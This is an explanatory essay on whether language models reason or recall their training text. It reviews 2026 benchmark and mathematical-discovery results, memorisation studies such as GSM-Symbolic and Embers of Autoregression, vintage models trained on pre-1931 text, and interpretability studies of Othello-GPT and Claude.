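DeepSeek (2026) pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, about 110 times as many as GPT-3 had. The company was still working on adding inputs other than text when it published its technical report. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the base model scores 92.6% on GSM8K and 64.5% on MATH. It also solves 76.8% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, on the first attempt. The base model learned by next-token prediction, but not only from human writing, because DeepSeek added records of AI agents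 at work during mid-training. It did remove mass-produced machine text from its web data.

For the finished model, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using RL, and then trained a single model to match their outputs. Users can choose how much that model writes before it answers:

| Test | Non-thinking mode | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
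| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 35.3% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| Apex (very hard competition problems) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

The mathematics prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning even in non-thinking mode, but the model had room for only about 8,000 tokens, compared with 384,000 at maximum effort. The comparison is therefore between short chains of reasoning and very long ones. Long chains helped least with fixing software, probably because the model could already work in stages on those tasks, running commands and reading the results over as many as 500 steps.

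DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 95.2% on the HMMT problems, about level with three leading models that accept images: GPT-5.4 (97.7%), Claude Opus 4.6 (96.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.7%). It also had the highest rating of the models DeepSeek compared on Codeforces, a programming competition site, where it would have ranked 23rd among human competitors. With a setup that used much more computation and combined ordinary reasoning with machine-checked proofs, DeepSeek-V4 scored a perfect 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a very difficult contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. On Apex, DeepSeek scored 38.3%, well below Gemini's 60.9% and GPT-5.4's 54.1%. That gap may not be due to images, since the companies also differ in computing power, data and training methods.

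Like the gpt-oss scores, these results show that text is enough data for a model to learn competition mathematics, and they show the same for programming. The base model's scores are a better measure of what prediction alone can do than the non-thinking mode's scores, because that mode is part of a model that RL influenced.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, also develops its main GLM models for text and keeps vision in a separate family, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and it was the leading open model when it came out in June, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a deeplearning.ai news item. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, scored 89.4% on the HMMT problems and 11.5% on Apex in DeepSeek's tests.

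The newer GLM-5.3 is also text-only, and users cannot turn off its reasoning. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai and security teams in China used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one that dated from 1981. Finding a flaw that programmers have missed for decades is better evidence of reasoning about code than a benchmark score, but prediction was again only part of the training. The GLM team also uses RL, with software named in its *GLM 5* repository.

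Text-only models are becoming rarer among the most capable models. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on images as well as text. In August 2026, DeepSeek released a version of its smaller V4 model with vision, which beat the text-only original on six of seven text benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). The new version came out four months after the original, so the improvement may not be due to vision. The next model in the line, V4.1 Flash, handles images as standard, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page.

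### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike contest problems, research problems have no known answer and no solution short enough for a student to find in a few hours. In early 2026 the First Proof project gave AI systems ten research problems. OpenAI's model appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, and together they at least partly solved as many as eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

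The pace increased sharply in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a single model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the 372, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

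Later that month, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves up to three variables, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better methods had reduced the exponent to a fraction of n, but the hypothesis held that any method would still take exponential time in the worst case, as the mathematician John D. Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026).

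Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method with no such limit. Here n is the number of variables, and o(n) is a quantity that shrinks as a share of n as n grows. If the exponent were n divided by its base-2 logarithm, it would be a tenth of n at about 1,000 variables and a twentieth at about a million. The algorithm also counts all the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred long novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal version in Lean.

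None of this makes 3-SAT easier to solve on a real computer. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider examined the parallel result from OpenAI and found that even the better version of its algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The achievement is mathematical reasoning about what is possible in principle. It is also a large advance on the language models of early 2025, most of which struggled with individual 3-SAT puzzles. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RL, whose chains of thought resembled a search that backs up when it reaches a dead end.

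On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder notes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months to early December.

Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have looked up the answers. This makes the results stronger evidence of reasoning than any benchmark score. They are weak evidence about where the reasoning came from, because OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models with RL and on images, and neither has published a version of these experiments with a base model. Prediction may have supplied most of the ability or only a starting point for the later training, and the results are consistent with either.

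People also disagree somewhat about what kind of reasoning this is. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI results were generally either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove or new applications of known techniques. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, which makes the first half of that description hard to defend.

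The second half holds up better, though it may not be much of a criticism. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in unexpected places before, and he remarked that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. OpenAI's model had applied this one to two problems that he thought could hardly have been further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

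## Is it reasoning, or recall of the training text?

Nobody could have looked up the proofs that AI systems found in 2026, but most tests of language models use questions that resemble text on the web, so a model might do well on them largely by remembering. *Recitation over Reasoning*, by Yan, Xu and colleagues, subtly changes the conditions of elementary-school problems to test whether models are reciting solutions they saw during training.

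A model can use what it learned from its training text in different ways. Asked for 48 plus 76, it might retrieve a stored answer, which is not reasoning. Given a school word problem, it might recall the solution to a similar one and put in the new numbers. Or it might have learned from many examples how to add, and it is reasoning if it applies that method to numbers it has never seen together. Most of the dispute is about the second case, where the recalled solution works only if the new problem has the same structure as the old one.

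If models mostly recall their training text, they should be less accurate when someone alters a familiar question without making it harder, and more accurate when the training text contains many similar passages. The training documents that most affect an answer should contain that answer. Models should also fail on subjects missing from their training text.

The simplest form of the problem is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of it in results on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse on the 2025 problems, which had less time to spread across the web. This is weak evidence because the competition has so few problems each year.

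### Common answers and rare ones

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding takes the same work whatever the message is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that language models would still decode likely messages better than unlikely ones, because they had learned by predicting likely text.

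"Embers of Autoregression" took 100 sentences from a news site and made an altered version of each by replacing some words with improbable ones and shuffling the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the sentences were written in a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the originals but only 13% of the altered ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

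GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. It did much better with a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places than with one that shifts them by two. The shift of 13 is about 60 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers on forums. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

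McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input given output) × P(output)

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong message, so the second factor matters only when the model's knowledge is imperfect. Suppose its knowledge of the cipher favours the correct but odd sentence over a fluent wrong one by 20 to 1, but the fluent sentence is 1,000 times likelier as English. The model will then prefer the wrong answer by 50 to 1. GPT-4's mistakes often look like this. For example, with a shift of 12, it decoded the enciphered form of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

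This suggests that GPT-4 could apply the method only unreliably and filled the gaps with likely text. It is poor evidence that GPT-4 looked answers up, since few of those news sentences can have appeared online in cipher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, and they mostly asked for answers without intermediate steps.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been trained with RL to improve its chains of thought. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly closed. The new model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. A gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The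 model was also still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more tokens before giving unlikely answers. Long chains of thought seem to have made the method more reliable without removing the bias toward familiar text.

### Altered school problems

Apple researchers applied a more direct test to GSM8K, the set of school word problems on which chain-of-thought prompting had done so well. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each problem contained a remark that should not affect the answer. They gave 25 models eight solved examples and asked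 them to work step by step. The results for four of them were:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

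The small drops for new names and numbers are weak evidence of memorisation. Almost all the models scored lower on the new versions, but they were all tested on the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than their variants, every model would score lower on the variants even if it had memorised nothing. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions did contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. They retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after accounting for the larger numbers.

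One hundred templates are too few to detect a small effect, so a model may do slightly worse on new versions even when the result is not significant. The explanations for the drop also varied from model to model. Microsoft's phi-2 no longer showed a drop when it could write a program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than learned patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues had conceded that their results would not be significant under a different test, though they thought such testing added little to their main point.

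Memory may still have helped some models answer the original GSM8K questions. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that weakening an internal signal linked to reasoning hurt four models' performance more on the altered questions than on the originals.

The irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops, which chance cannot explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) suggests that these drops occurred because many such remarks are ambiguous. Apple had not released its set, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged the remarks to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those questions, the models lost zero to two percentage points, which could be chance.

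Some of the rejected remarks were clearly relevant, such as one that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. But the filtering is partly circular, because it keeps the remarks that a strong language model recognises as irrelevant, and other strong models will probably recognise those too. Claude and GPT-5.5 often disagreed about which remarks to keep, but the drop disappeared whichever model did the filtering.

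Ambiguity also does not explain every mistake in the original study. One question gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that they had been 10% cheaper last year, and asked what the buyer should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview applied the discount and answered $261.90. In errors like this, models in 2024 seem to have used every number in a school problem, whether or not it was relevant. The 2026 results suggest that the leading models now mostly avoid this, at least at this level of mathematics.

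### Puzzles of adjustable length

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tried to avoid contamination by using puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

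Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on, with counterparts that do not. The counterparts did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on the hardest. Just before that point, the reasoning models also began writing shorter chains, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had not learned problem-solving methods that generalise.

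*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, found serious faults in the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the researchers set such puzzles and marked every answer wrong. The Hanoi test also required models to write out every move. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models usually got it right for 15 disks.

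The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the larger puzzles, but the one about length is less decisive. Most models collapsed before nine disks, and a nine-disk solution needs only about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their solutions short, citing outputs that included a note about leaving out the rest to save space. That may explain some failures, but longer solutions also create more chances for error. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete a ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time.

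The programs don't show whether the models were reasoning or recalling either. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for students, so a model could easily have memorised it. A better test would use an equally simple puzzle that nobody had written about. Newer models can write longer answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's limit of 384,000 tokens would fit all 32,767 moves of the 15-disk solution, although the model would still have to get every move right.

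Lawsen also argues more generally that the number of moves is a bad measure of a puzzle's difficulty. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas finding the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks requires searching through many possibilities. A model may therefore manage a hundred Hanoi moves and fail on a much shorter puzzle of another kind. Recall would also explain this pattern, since the Tower of Hanoi is the most familiar of the four puzzles.

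### Which documents shaped the answer

In a 2024 study, Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for evidence of recall in the training data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had carried more or less weight in training. They studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their pretraining text. They compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

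The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one kind, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, and many of these documents showed the procedure in a formula or code.

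This is good evidence that the models aren't recalling stored answers, at least for simple problems. It is weaker evidence that they aren't reusing stored solutions with new numbers, because a model could learn either a general method or a template from a page that works out one slope. The sample was also a small part of the training text, and estimates from influence functions are approximate.

### Models that have never read about computers

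Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by leaving a whole subject out of the training text. Vintage models are trained only on text from before a chosen date, which excludes everything that came later. The clearest example is the Python test of talkie, the model trained on English from before 1931. Its training text contained no code, so it could not have recalled solutions to the programming problems. Its few successes must have come from the examples in the prompt and from general skills learned from old books.

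In the best of these successes, the model wrote a decoding function by changing a plus to a minus, which Levine and colleagues think suggests an understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, though, a model that mostly copied its examples and sometimes altered a character might find the same answer by luck. Comparing how often the model changed the right character with how often it changed others would help distinguish understanding from luck.

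Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Web-trained models did far better on the Python test, though the vintage models improved slowly as they got larger. Most of a modern model's programming ability therefore depends on having read code. This does not show that the ability is recall, since people also have to learn a programming language before they can use it.

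The gap was smaller in other subjects. The twins performed similarly on basic language understanding and working with numbers. The modern twin did better on knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 cut the overall gap roughly in half. Levine and colleagues attribute the rest partly to scanning errors and partly to the subjects that old books cover.

Some of the later text that the filter missed was about politics. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and that the 13-billion-parameter version shows knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks about politics matter little for the Python test, but a leaked account of relativity would invalidate a test of whether a model can discover it.

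*A Language Model from 1913* introduces a stricter vintage model, TypewriterLM, released in June 2026. It has 7.24 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, going through the text about two and a half times. For the chat versions, they allowed only answers built from the words of old documents. They compared the base model with others on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene:

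| Base model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so the vintage models learned something that carries over to modern questions. However, TypewriterLM is only slightly above chance on the harder science set. These tests also measure both knowledge and reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about the recall hypothesis than the Python test.

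In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers selected HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite them in the prose of the early 1800s. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder or easier, both scores should have moved in the same direction. Each model did better in the style most common in its training text, as McCoy and colleagues would predict. Qwen still did much better than TypewriterLM on the rewritten questions, so familiar style accounts for only part of its ability.

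Later text leaked into TypewriterLM's training data too. Its makers traced its knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a journal that a library had catalogued under the year of its first issue. In their test of historical events, no vintage model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, even by a lenient standard. That low figure is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because the models also recalled few events from before their cutoffs. By a strict standard, the best TypewriterLM chat version got 6.2% of those earlier events right, and talkie's got 34.5%.

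Larger vintage models would make better tests. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 that summer. They also estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Could a language model have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would be hard to explain as recall. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, thinks that a language model could not do it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, bases the argument on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished:

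- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain wets the street, and it has rained, so the street is wet.
- Induction finds a rule from many cases. The street has been wet after every rainfall, so rain wets the street.
- Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. The street is wet, so perhaps it has rained.

Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but he argues that neither kind of reasoning could have produced general relativity. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's starting assumptions, because they were the premises, or inferred them from patterns in the data, because the data gave almost no reason to doubt Newton. Experiments had by then confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain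 with an undiscovered planet. Einstein described the step from experience to new axioms as a jump. Zahavy thinks Einstein made that jump by imagining physical situations, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of doing the same without a model of the physical world.

The history is a good argument that discovery is more than compressing observations, but a less convincing one about what text can teach. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein also had theoretical motives. He disliked the division of physics into particles and fields, and he took from Ernst Mach the conviction that no frame of reference should be special. Physicists had discussed these problems in print, so a model trained on the writing of the time would have much more to work from than a table of planetary positions. Language models can also perform some kinds of abduction, since a model that traces a program's failure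 to a particular line is proposing an explanation for a surprising result. The claim must therefore be about inventing new rules, which people also do much less often.

The mathematical results of 2026 partly answer this question. A written proof is a deduction, but finding one usually involves guessing an intermediate statement that would imply the desired result, which is close to Peirce's abduction. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the solutions that Roman Sauer called deeply creative required many such guesses, including some that applied ideas from one field to another. They are strong evidence against a version of the thesis in which models can only work out the consequences of ideas people give them.

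They do not refute the claim about premises, because people posed the questions and the models answered them within axioms that mathematicians already accepted. A model could also check its guesses by trying to complete the proof, whereas Einstein could not have found out by calculation alone whether his postulates were true of the world. Even if one of these systems produced a new physical theory, that would not show that text prediction was enough, because the systems have had other training too.

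Vintage models are not yet suitable for the relativity test. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, one of the projects that Levine and colleagues list, was an early attempt to get a model trained on old text to rediscover ideas from relativity and quantum physics. Hla's GPT-1900 has an early enough cutoff, but its base model scores no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, so a failure to find relativity would be uninformative. *A Language Model from 1913* points out that the chat version learned from answers written freely by modern language models. Those models already know about relativity, so a success would be suspect too.

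## What happens inside the network when it predicts?

A model can reach a correct answer by a method or from memory, and researchers often can't tell which from a test score. They can also examine the computation itself by recording every number the network calculates while it processes a text. The values each layer passes on are called activations. They come without labels, so the hard part is finding out what they represent.

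### Reading activations and changing them

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a network reads the moves of a board game. Researchers record its activations after each move and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to infer from them what is on each square. If the probe is also accurate on games it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the board.

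But the network may not use that information. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from activations that only store the list of moves. To guard against this, researchers run the same probe on a network with random weights, or use only simple probes, such as linear ones, which take weighted sums of the activations.

Researchers test whether the network uses this information by intervening on its activations. They change the activations partway through a forward pass so that the probe decodes a different board, let the network finish, and check whether its next move fits the new board. A successful edit is much stronger evidence of use than an accurate probe, because the moves would not change in this way if the network did not use the board information.

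### A board game learned from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) applied both methods to Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. Trapped discs flip to the player's color. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares were adjacent.

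On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, compared with 26% on a network with random weights. The researchers then edited the activations to change one square, such as from white to black. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board.

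The researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. This last result is the best evidence in the study, because the network can't have memorised the legal moves for an impossible position.

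The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work well on the same network if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. A failed probe may therefore only mean that researchers were looking for the wrong quantity. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

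### Learning cause and effect from text

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The lowest is about association, such as whether people who take a drug recover more often. The next is about intervention, such as what would happen if a doctor gave everyone the drug. The highest is about counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Data about one level are generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively collected data can therefore only learn associations.

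Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that text also describes interventions and their results, as when Alice drinks from a bottle in Wonderland and shrinks. To test whether a network can learn from such descriptions, they invented a simple language for describing systems of four variables. Each variable equals a fixed number, plus or minus some of the variables before it, plus a little random noise. Ten numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, define a system, so there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible systems.

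Some of the training text gave sample values from a named system, often after an intervention had fixed one or two variables. The rest gave counterfactual questions with answers. For example, suppose B equals A plus noise, and A was 2 and B was 2.1. The noise was then 0.1, so if A had been −1, B would have been −0.9. To answer such questions, the network needs information about how the system works and a way to carry the noise over to the imagined case.

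For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included sample values but no counterfactual questions. The network's average error on questions about those systems was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. It did equally well on the other systems. It must have inferred from noisy samples how each of the 1,000 systems behaved, then applied a procedure learned from questions about other systems. The network therefore learned to reason, in the sense used here, by next-token prediction alone.

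Linear probes on the network's activations could partly recover the ten numbers that define a system. They read one number almost perfectly, and their best accuracy on each of the others was between 50% and 77%, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers then changed one number from 0 to 1 in the activations, and the network's predictions moved to the correct values for the changed system. They made this edit in the third layer, where the probe could read that number only about 40% of the time, so the probes seem to reveal only part of how the network stores a system.

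The experiment contradicts the claim that training on prediction can never take a network past association. It is consistent with Pearl's mathematics, because the training text included interventions and many worked counterfactuals. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude more cautiously that prediction "may be sufficient" for internal causal models to emerge. Real text is much messier and rarely describes the same system so many times.

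### A city, a state and a rhyme

Researchers studying a large language model don't have a list of board squares or causal weights to look for. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second, more readable network to approximate parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This second network has 30 million components, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The researchers trace which features strengthen or weaken others to form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, then test it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

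Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

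Replacing Texas with California inside the model made it answer with California's capital, which would not have happened if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The model combined two facts within a single forward pass. The trace also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so both recall and reasoning contributed to the answer.

The second case is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers could also steer the model towards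 a different final word, but only at the line break.

In a further test on 25 poems, researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Planning like this is compatible with next-token prediction because poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a network that predicts the rhyme early can better predict the words that lead up to it.

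To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, then combined the two results to get 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 in effect stored one entry in the addition table. The same feature was active in very different contexts, such as predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. The model therefore combined a memorised fact with a method it could apply to new cases.

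These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found the traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and features for planned words in about half of the poems. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had training beyond pretraining, so the traces can't show that prediction alone produced these circuits. Othello-GPT and the causal network are better evidence on that point, although their worlds are far simpler.

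### Reasoning without written steps

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a language model could combine information scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any steps or seeing the distances in its prompt. A model trained on individual pairs of inputs and outputs could also state the function that connected them. These abilities were unreliable, especially in smaller models.

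Balesni and colleagues (2024) report a related limitation in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught models invented facts, so that no model could have memorised the answer to a question that combined them. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

Models have become much better at combining real facts. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately:

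| Model | Two facts in a row | Three facts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

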